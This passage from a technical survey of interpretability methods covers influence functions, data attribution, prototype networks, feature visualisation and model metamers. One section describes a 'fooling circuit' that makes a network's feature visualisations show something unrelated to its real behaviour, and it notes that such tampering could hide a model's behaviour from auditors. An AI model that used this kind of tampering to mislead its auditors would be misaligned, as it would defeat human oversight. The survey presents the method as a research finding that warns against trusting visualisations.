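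The training gradient of (2, 5) is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, so the point's influence on the test loss is −(−1) × ½ × (−2) = −1. The formula predicts that removing the point will raise the loss by ⅓. The other rows follow in the same way, and the prediction for a pair of points is the sum of their individual predictions.

| Removed | Predicted slope | Slope after refitting | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
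|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.33 | 2.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| (1, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 1.67 | 1.00 | +0.33 | +1.50 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 5) | 1.67 | 0 | +0.33 | +4.00 |

The formula ranks the three single removals correctly but badly underestimates the effect of removing (2, 5). That point supplies two thirds of the curvature, which the formula still includes after the point is removed. In a data set of 50,000 examples, one example rarely matters so much.

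The effect of removing a group of training points is harder to predict, because one point's influence can depend on which others are present. The point (1, 2) has no influence because it lies on the fitted line, but once (2, 5) is missing, only (1, 2) keeps the slope above zero. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) added second-order terms for this reason and found that the terms improved predictions for groups in linear models.

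### Approximations for large networks

The Hessian of a network with p weights has p² entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using repeated multiplications to compute only the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. But the Hessian of a deep network often has no usable inverse, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions.

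Barez and colleagues describe a common repair, which replaces H with G + λI. Here G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, and λ is a small positive number. This makes the matrix invertible, but the score no longer approximates retraining without z. Instead, it describes how the weights would respond to a change in the importance of z if they also had to stay close to their old values and keep the network's old predictions.

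G is still far too large for a language model. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the matrix by a product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion. EK-FAC refines this approximation by correcting its eigenvalues, and researchers have used it on models with billions of weights. The option that needs the least compute is to ignore curvature and take the dot product of the two gradients, but rescaling the weights can change this score even when the function stays the same.

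### Scores from retraining and from checkpoints

Datamodels avoid the Hessian by retraining. The method trains many networks on random subsets of the data and records each one's output on the test example. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this output from which training examples were present. The regression coefficients are the scores. TRAK is designed to estimate the same scores with only a few trained networks. It treats each network as linear around its final weights, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the resulting scores over the networks.

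TracIn instead follows the training run. One step of gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, lowers the test loss by about η times the dot product of the test gradient and the training gradient. The practical version adds up these products at saved checkpoints θₜ:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ).

TracIn and removal can give different answers for the same example. Suppose the three-point regression starts from a slope of 0. At that checkpoint the test gradient is −3 and the gradient of (1, 2) is −2. Their product is 6, so the point gets a positive TracIn score, which means that training on it lowers the test loss. But removing the point doesn't change the final slope, because the other two points lead to the same one.

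For text, one can also search the training data for word-for-word matches, as OLMoTrace does for corpora of trillions of tokens. Barez and colleagues note that a match may reveal memorised text but doesn't explain how a model produced a translation or a chain of reasoning.

### Do the scores predict retraining?

In Koh and Liang's own checks, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, even though training had not converged. However, Koh and Liang retrained this network from its existing weights, so the test provides little evidence about retraining from scratch.

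Larger networks gave worse results. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites several papers that found only moderate correlations, including *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* by Basu, Pope and Feizi. *MAGIC* measures accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers remove a random subset of the training data, retrain the network, record its loss on a test example, and repeat for many subsets. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, so 1 means the predicted ranking is perfect and 0 means it is no better than chance. The LDS doesn't penalise errors in size, such as the one for (2, 5).

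MAGIC, a method by Ilyas and Engstrom, differentiates the test loss backwards through every update of the training run, which gives the exact first-order effect of each training example. With 1% of the data removed, its LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

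This accuracy requires the initial weights and the order of the data to stay fixed, so that the missing examples are the only difference between runs. Small changes in the data must also have smooth effects on training, which many standard procedures don't guarantee. Explaining each test prediction takes as much computation as three to five training runs, though Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation for large sets of predictions by differentiating weighted combinations of them.

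*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. Clipping the intermediate gradients stopped the overflow, but the resulting predictions had an LDS of 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. MAGIC therefore worked for a short stretch of training, but users who ask where a skill came from usually want an answer that covers the whole run.

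The rankings of individual blocks of text also did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, where the rank correlation was at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks across runs. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from one stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of this effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

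Other tests check whether the top-ranked examples contain the information that the model needed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. It then took the test items that only the full model got right and measured how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. The share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A standard keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

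The misses were often related to the answer. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have influenced the model, which could have learned that "Paris" is a likely answer without learning the fact from any one sentence. A low hit rate can therefore mean that the scores are wrong or that the model learned differently than the researchers expected.

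*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on fictitious facts, which the model could only have learned from known documents. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Some decline is reasonable, since deleting one of fifty documents would barely affect the answer. But unrelated documents ranked above the right ones, which would mislead anyone using the ranking to trace a fact.

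Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives that token, so a document the model has learned well gets a score near zero, like the point (1, 2) in the regression. They removed this factor and tested the new scores on a separate benchmark by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the largest deletion, the new scores increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the drop increased from 30% to 46% when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

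The choice among the many attribution methods can decide who gets the credit or the blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a data set.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network builds the comparison with training examples into the classifier. In ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. Every class has several prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, and training sets each prototype equal to the vector of a patch from a real training image. For a new image, the network finds the patch vector closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance d² between them into a similarity,

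log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant. A final linear layer adds up the weighted similarities to get the class scores. The explanation shows the matching patches side by side, such as the head of the bird in the new photograph and the head of a bird in a training photograph.

Unlike an influence score, this similarity is part of the calculation that produces the answer. But it compares representations, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that images can have similar representations without sharing anything a person would recognise. If the convolutional layers discard a difference between two patches, both patches get the same similarity score. The pair of pictures shows the user that the network matched them, but not which properties they have in common.

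People often fail to see the resemblance. *This looks like what?* (2025) reproduces a case in which ProtoTree, a related network, gave similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to bird parts that may look quite different to a person. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching patches. All the other methods in the comparison except TesNet did worse than ProtoPNet, so newer designs had mostly not brought similarity scores closer to what people see.

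*DisParQ* (2026) makes some progress on a related problem, the consistency of prototypes. It showed 120 participants the patches that most strongly matched a single prototype and asked how consistently the patches depicted one thing. Participants rated its prototypes as more consistent than those of two other methods. Consistency makes a prototype easier to name, but a new patch can still match it for a reason that nobody sees.

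### From a training example to a computation

Training-data attribution is most useful when a model's errors come from its training data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They first removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The problem was not clear from its coefficients, since 14 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. But for one of the errors, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patients.

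Influence scores can also distinguish models that give the same answer. In another of their experiments, a support vector machine and a neural network both recognised a photograph of a clownfish as a fish. For the support vector machine, the influential training images were those with pixels similar to the photograph's. For the neural network, the two most helpful images shared distinctive features of clownfish, and some photographs of dogs also helped. But a list of clownfish photographs doesn't reveal whether the network used the stripes, the colour or the background.

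Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, locate the influential region of a training image by taking the gradient of the influence score with respect to the image's pixels and drawing the result as a heat map. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog. The map gives no more information about the network's computation than other gradient maps do.

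Different data can produce the same function. The slope of 2 in the regression came from three points, but the single point (1, 2) would have given it too. The two models would agree on every input but have different training-data explanations. These explanations therefore cannot show what a network ignores, which depends only on the function. Barez and colleagues do not generally count training-data attribution as a mechanistic method, but they describe a recent variant, Concept Influence, that scores training examples by their effect on a concept represented inside the model instead of on the model's output. Its results depend on whether that concept was identified correctly.

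## Visualising units and reconstructing inputs from activations

Most of the methods so far explain a network's output. Two other families explain activations inside the network by producing images. Feature visualisation searches for an input that strongly activates one unit, while reconstruction searches for an input whose activations match those of a whole layer. Many inputs usually fit equally well, so either method needs a rule for choosing one, and that rule can determine much of what the image shows.

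### Activation maximisation

Let a(x) be the activation of a chosen unit for the input x. Feature visualisation, also known as activation maximisation, looks for

x* = arg max over x: a(x) − λR(x),

where the regulariser R penalises unnatural-looking inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network's weights stay fixed. The search usually starts from random noise and climbs the gradient. In the basic version, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out, there is no regulariser and each step replaces x with x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size. This finds only a local maximum, so different starting points can lead to different pictures.

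Without a regulariser, the result usually looks like noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likens these fine-grained patterns to those in adversarial examples, and the cause is probably the same. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and gradient ascent moves each one in the direction that raises the activation. Changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large effect. Photographs hardly ever contain such patterns, so training does little to suppress the network's response to them.

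*SALVE* (2025) combines three common remedies: penalties on large pixel values, penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), and random transformations of the image at each step. With random shifts and rotations, for example, a pattern survives only if it still activates the unit after small movements.

In the example network, the input we find by maximising the output can depend heavily on the penalty. Suppose we start from (0.2, 0.3, 0.7) with no penalty. Small gradient steps raise x1 and x2 equally until they add up to 1, and the search stops at (0.45, 0.55, 0.7), with x3 still at its random starting value. If we penalise the sum of squares, with λ between 0 and 1, the best input is (½, ½, 0). If we penalise |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| instead, the best inputs are those with three equal values of at least ½. Because the network ignores x3, the value of x3 in the result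 depends only on the starting point or the penalty.

### What image priors add

A regulariser is an assumption about which images are likely, known as an image prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the input that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is the most probable input under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), where exp(−λR(x)) acts as the prior. Penalising total variation, for instance, amounts to assuming that images are smooth, and it tends to produce oversmoothed images.

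The most probable image can also be very atypical. If 150,000 pixel values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is uniform, with every value at 0. Yet almost every sample is about 388 away from it and looks like television static. An optimised picture can likewise be an extreme case that resembles nothing in the data.

Generator networks provide a stronger prior. The search runs over the generator's input codes, as it does for some counterfactuals, so every candidate looks fairly natural. However, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that this makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs may well draw the whole bird for a unit that responds only to beaks.

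Zhou and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that activated one internal feature of a vision model, while also steering the generator towards a fixed text prompt. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8. The content of the pictures changed substantially with little change in the activation they were supposed to explain.

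Adversarial training makes the pictures from gradient ascent more coherent by changing the network rather than the search. Training on inputs altered to cause errors leaves fewer directions in which tiny changes raise an activation. However, the pictures are evidence only about the adversarially trained network, and a normally trained network with the same architecture may respond to different things.

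### Reconstructing an input from a representation

Reconstruction, or feature inversion, starts from a layer's activations h and looks for

arg min over x: ‖Φ(x) − h‖².

*Readout Representation* (2025) defines the solution as a set of inputs, since many inputs may reach the minimum. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for one such input by gradient descent on the pixels, with a regulariser that favoured natural-looking images. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a decoder, a second network that takes activations and returns an image. A decoder takes longer to set up but then needs only one pass per image.

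In the example network, all inputs with x1 + x2 = 1 share the hidden activations (1, 0). Given these activations, optimisation with a small penalty on squared input values returns an input close to (½, ½, 0). A decoder trained to minimise squared error on inputs drawn uniformly from the cube returns the average of all inputs with these activations, which is (½, ½, ½). The two methods give different values for x3 because the activations contain no information about it. With images, averaging many possible inputs produces blur, and in a deep network the average may not have the right activations.

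This problem is worse in later layers, which have usually discarded more information. Rombach and colleagues scored the decoder's images for AlexNet, an early image classifier, by comparing them statistically with real photographs. Lower scores are better. The decoder scored 25.2 from the last convolutional layer and 352.6 from the output. Their own method, which uses an invertible network to sample the missing information, scored 27.4 from the output. Both methods used the same output, so the difference comes from the sampling.

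Modern decoders fill in the missing information with image generators. *FeatInv* (2025) feeds a network's feature map into Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, together with the prompt "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", so a sharp result is not evidence that the feature map contained fine detail. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) state in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that restoring an image from features requires generating plausible details. Their method uses the features to choose where generation starts and to steer it throughout. Earlier methods either started from noise unrelated to the features or stopped using the features after the start.

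One way to separate the two contributions is to generate several images from the same activations, as Rombach and colleagues do. The representation doesn't determine whatever varies between these images. Features that stay the same are weaker evidence that the representation determines them, because they may come from the generator. If nearly all the generator's training photographs of cows include grass, it may produce grass every time, even if the activations contain no information about it.

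Decoders can also fail on activations unlike those they normally receive. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) examined Diffusion Lens, a method that feeds intermediate activations to an image generator, on a vision transformer with 48 blocks. The pictures began to resemble the input only around block 30. Many individual components produced pictures that resembled each other but not the input, and didn't consistently match the pictures from the combined activations. Such pictures may show how the generator handles unfamiliar activations rather than what the components contribute.

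### Can people predict a unit from its picture?

If a visualisation shows what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's activation on new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image classifier used in much of the work on feature visualisation. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated a given feature map. To help them, they had either synthetic images or photographs from the data set that produced extreme activations.

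Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Guessing would give 50%, and participants with no reference images did little better. Experts did no better than lay people, and using units with especially clear visualisations made little difference. The natural references may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain behaviour on natural inputs, which seems right for anyone who wants to know how the network will behave in use.

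Synthetic images had no clear advantage over natural ones in helping people judge which part of a photograph activates a unit, although the task should have favoured them. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, so they can't easily show which of the two a unit needs, while synthetic images might isolate the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch over a different region, and asked people which version activated the unit more. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including natural images, and 60% with no reference images.

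A larger study suggests that the problem isn't specific to one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones for every model. Adversarial training made the synthetic images from one architecture, ResNet-50, substantially more helpful, but natural images were still far more helpful.

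These tests were easy because they used the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in the data set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images and also dropped sharply with natural ones. Both kinds of reference image show the top of a unit's activation range, and people could apply little of what they learned from them to the rest of the range.

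### Visualisations that do not match behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They built a "fooling circuit" from a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

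B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = ReLU(B + C).

On a photograph, E = 1 switches off B, so A behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation, E = 0 switches off C, and the search produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the visualisations in the last layer of Inception V1 this way. E made a few mistakes, which lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

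Their second method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that stay inactive until activations exceed the natural range. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relies on visualisations.

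Their next experiment used Inception V1 without tampering with it. They visualised its class units, such as the one for cats, and compared the activations that each visualisation produced in earlier layers with those from real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, a cat visualisation was about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualisation therefore produces a high cat score largely through different activations from those that real cat photographs produce. The experiment covered one visualisation method and only units in the last layer, so the result may not extend to units in the middle of a network.

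Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better optimisation can't make the method reliable in general. Suppose a perfect search returns the inputs where a function f reaches its minimum and maximum, along with the two values. Always predicting the midpoint between these values gives an error of at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. No rule for using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that f is a neural network, because for any f and any prediction rule, some other network has the same visualisation and makes the rule wrong by at least half the range. The result also holds for functions known to be piecewise linear or monotonic.

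The running example illustrates the theorem. For both the example network and x1·x2, a search could return a minimum of 0 at (0, 0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1, 1). But at (1, 0, 0) the network gives 1 and x1·x2 gives 0, so any prediction of the value there based only on the visualisation is wrong by at least ½ for one of them.

Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, this result concerns guarantees over a whole class of functions. Visualisations can still help with the networks that training produces, as the 82% accuracy on extreme images shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

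### Attempts at more faithful pictures

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, optimises a picture to match real reference images instead of maximising an activation. The reference images either activate the unit or belong to a class, and the picture's activations in several layers should have the same distribution as theirs. For each channel, VITAL sorts both sets of activations and penalises the differences between values of the same rank. This discourages repeated patterns, because a picture filled with eyes would have too many high activations in an eye channel.

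A unit that detects ears may be active in images that also contain grass, and matching all the activations would reproduce the grass. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each activation by its relevance to the target unit. The pictures were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including in a user study, but they depend on the choice of reference images and on an imperfect attribution method. Sorting also discards the position of each activation, which may be why VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

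Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid an explicit image prior. They start from a real photograph and take a few steps along the pullback, their substitute for the gradient. After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", photographs with no ostriches showed recognisable necks, eyes and beaks, whereas steps along the gradient mostly produced noise. The method uses no generator, so the beaks can't have come from one. However, the starting photograph supplies much of the natural appearance, and the pullback doesn't point exactly in the direction in which the real output rises fastest.

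Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions with a required average activation, the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x)),

where β controls how strongly the activation counts. For example, suppose 90% of images have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 2. If exp(β) = 10, the three groups make up about 32%, 32% and 36% of q. Strong activations become much more common, but weaker ones remain, whereas a search for the maximum would return only the third group.

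In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and had people rate on a scale of 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared concept. The average was 2.92, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two earlier methods at similar activations. The raters didn't have to predict activations, and the comparison left out natural photographs, which had beaten synthetic images in the earlier studies. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that affect the model.

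### From one image to a set

Even an accurate image of the input that maximises a unit's response shows only one of many inputs that produce nearly the same response. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate this problem using two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle when the light and dark bands are in a certain position, whereas a complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bands fall. A realistic complex cell still responds slightly more strongly to one position, so activation maximisation can return the same striped patch for both cells and fail to show the invariance that distinguishes them.

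Restarting the search from different noise doesn't solve this. For a model of a complex cell, four of six searches ended at the same image. Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images together, maximising

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min over i ≠ j: d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where P is a model of natural images and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. They used the minimum distance because the average can be large even when the images form just two tight clusters. For each unit they chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

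In one early layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, this increased the minimum distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100. Units in a network with random weights were much less invariant, so most of the invariance came from training. Some units responded to a texture wherever its elements appeared, while others responded only to a shape in a fixed place but tolerated small deformations. ResNet-50, trained on the same task, had far fewer texture units in its early layers, a difference that ordinary activation maximisation would not have revealed.

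The method can still miss invariances. A batch of six images is a small sample, and the image model P rules out unnatural inputs to which a unit may respond equally well. The distance d also counts only differences that are still present at the preceding layer. In the example network, changing only x3 leaves this distance at zero, so the search is not rewarded for varying x3. Later methods look for such differences directly. Some construct model metamers, which match a natural image's activations at a chosen layer. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze, which moves an image as far as possible from a reference while preserving a unit's response.

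## Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

A computer screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light. This mixture differs physically from the yellow light of a street lamp, but the two can produce the same responses in the eye's three kinds of colour receptor, so that people cannot tell them apart. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers. Model metamers are the counterpart for neural networks. They are inputs made to produce nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen layer, and researchers use them to find out how different the two inputs can be.

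### Making a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that classify images or recognise spoken words. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a natural image or sound and record the activations A at one layer.
2. Start a new input from random noise and record its activations A′ at the same layer.
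3. Change the new input slightly in the direction that most reduces ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, with the network's weights fixed. Repeat this 24,000 times.
4. Check that the final match is much closer than chance would produce.
5. Ask people to classify the result.

Unlike most reconstruction methods, this procedure uses no image prior. Feather and colleagues left the prior out to measure how recognisable the result was without it.

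In the example network, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the input (0.6, 0.6, 1) has hidden activations (1.2, 0.2). If the search starts from the noise (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), the activations are initially (0.9, 0). Each step raises x1 and x2 equally, and the search stops at (0.35, 0.85, 0.4), which also has activations (1.2, 0.2). All three features differ from the original input. The value of x3 and the gap between x1 and x2 are the same as in the noise, because neither affects the activations.

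The second hidden unit is off at the start, so its gradient is zero and can't guide the search. In a large network, noise can switch off many ReLU units at once. Feather and colleagues therefore computed the gradient as if the ReLUs at the target layer had a slope of 1 everywhere.

A metamer's activations never match the original input's exactly, so the standard for a close enough match was based on 1,000,000 random pairs of training inputs. The similarity of each pair's activations was measured with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. A metamer passed only if its match with the original fell outside the range of these random pairs on all three measures. The network also had to give it the same class as the original, because later layers can amplify a small mismatch. In networks with skip connections, only layers where all the paths join were used.

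They tested whether people would put the metamer in the same category as the original, not whether the two looked the same. People notice many things that an object classifier doesn't need, so even a classifier with the right invariances for its task would fail a test based on appearance. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should put its metamers from every layer in the same category as the originals.

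### What people could recognise

The image experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the participant then clicked one of 16 icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one layer of one network.

In the first experiment, 22 people saw metamers from five standard image classifiers. In the second, 21 people saw metamers from five networks trained on larger data sets, including vision transformers. Metamers from early layers usually resembled the original and were easy to recognise. Recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to chance (1 in 16) at the last layers. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, and people's answers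 to them had no detectable pattern.

The result was the same for sound. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and identified the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. For both speech networks, metamers from late layers sounded like noise, and listeners recognized far fewer words.

Feather and colleagues tested several explanations for why the metamers became unrecognisable. Training with human labels is not the cause, because this also happened in self-supervised networks, which learn by giving similar representations to different crops of one image. A preference for texture over shape is not enough to explain it either, because training on pictures repainted in the style of various artworks reduces this preference but did not make the metamers more recognisable. The quality of the match also did not predict which metamers people recognised.

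Adversarial training made metamers clearly more recognisable in both image architectures tested, while training on random alterations of the same size did not. But metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs in every network, and the test overstates recognition because people choosing among 16 categories can guess correctly from a badly distorted image. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also made an ordinary network's metamers more recognisable, though less than adversarial training did.

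It isn't clear why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Its purpose is robustness, but among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with filters modelled on the visual cortex.

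In their most informative test, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks. When people failed to recognise a metamer, other networks usually failed too. The correlation between the two recognition rates was 0.86 across 219 layers of image networks and 0.94 across 144 layers of sound networks. If all the networks had the same invariances, they would have recognised one another's metamers, so much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks, since other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often.

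### Null directions

A metamer is one point in an equivalence class. The Jacobian J describes the class near a point. Its rows are the gradients of the layer's activations with respect to the input, so a small change u in the input changes the activations by about Ju. If Ju = 0, u is a null direction, and a tiny step along it leaves the activations unchanged to first order.

A Jacobian of rank r with d input features has d − r independent null directions. At (0.6, 0.6, 1), both rows of the example network's hidden-layer Jacobian are (1, 1, 0), so the rank is 1 and there are two null directions. One changes x3, and the other raises x1 while lowering x2 by the same amount. The output's gradient at this point is zero, so all three input features can change freely.

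Benfenati and Marta build a geometry from this idea in *A Singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks*. They measure the length of a small input step by how far it moves the output. Steps in null directions have length zero, so a path made of such steps stays inside one equivalence class. Their algorithm traces the class as a curve by repeatedly taking a short null step and recomputing the Jacobian, because null directions change from point to point. In the example, lowering x1 and x2 together leaves the output at 1 only until their sum reaches 1.

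The number of null directions is a poor measure of whether a network has learned the right things. A classifier that maps 224 × 224 colour images to 1,000 scores has 150,528 input features. It therefore has at least 149,528 null directions at every image where the Jacobian exists, whether it is excellent or untrained. It is more useful to ask which recognisable properties change along these directions.

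### Sampling what a layer discards

Rombach and colleagues answer that question for natural images. They use an invertible network, one whose calculation can run backwards because every output comes from exactly one input. First they train an autoencoder, whose encoder E compresses an image x into a vector z̄ and whose decoder D turns z̄ back into an image. This vector holds nearly everything about the image, including what the network under study discards. The invertible network t then takes z̄ together with the studied layer's activations z and extracts the remainder,

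v = t(z̄ | z).

Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution that does not depend on z, so that v contains only what z lacks. To examine one image, they keep its z, draw a random v, run t backwards and decode the result:

x̄ = D(t⁻¹(v | z)).

The layer has discarded the properties that vary from draw to draw. In the example network, z fixes x1 + x2, so v must supply x1 − x2 and x3.

Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a face recogniser that places photographs of the same person close together. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The variation among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that FaceNet discards most information in its deepest layers. Samples from deeper layers varied more in head pose, as they should for a face recogniser, but glasses stayed in the samples at every layer. When the researchers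 edited one property of a face at a time, changes to glasses and gender had especially large effects on FaceNet's output. The network may therefore fail to recognise people after they put on glasses.

The method confirmed ResNet-50's preference for texture. It produced valid images of the corresponding class from the activations for a patch of pure texture, but nothing recognisable from those for a photograph stripped of its usual texture. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures relied on shape instead. Another experiment tracked SqueezeNet, a small classifier, as it learned to recognise digits printed in random colours. Its representation captured the colours of the digit and the background early in training, and mostly the digit later.

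The method can also show what an adversarial attack changes. Rombach and colleagues made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a Siamese cat, which led ResNet-101 to classify it as a mountain lion. They combined the altered photograph's z with the original's v and decoded the result at several layers. The decoded animal gradually turned into a mountain lion from layer to layer. The attack had more effect at layers that discarded more information.

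These samples exclude unnatural inputs by design, so they can miss some of a layer's invariances. If one property always accompanies another in the training data, as grass does in photographs of cows, it can stay fixed in the samples even if the layer is invariant to it. Metamers made from noise avoid this problem, but they may show invariances that no natural image would reveal. Rombach and colleagues' method is a good starting point for learning how a face recogniser will treat ordinary photographs, but checking for deliberate manipulation also requires the unrestricted search.

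### Ignoring too much

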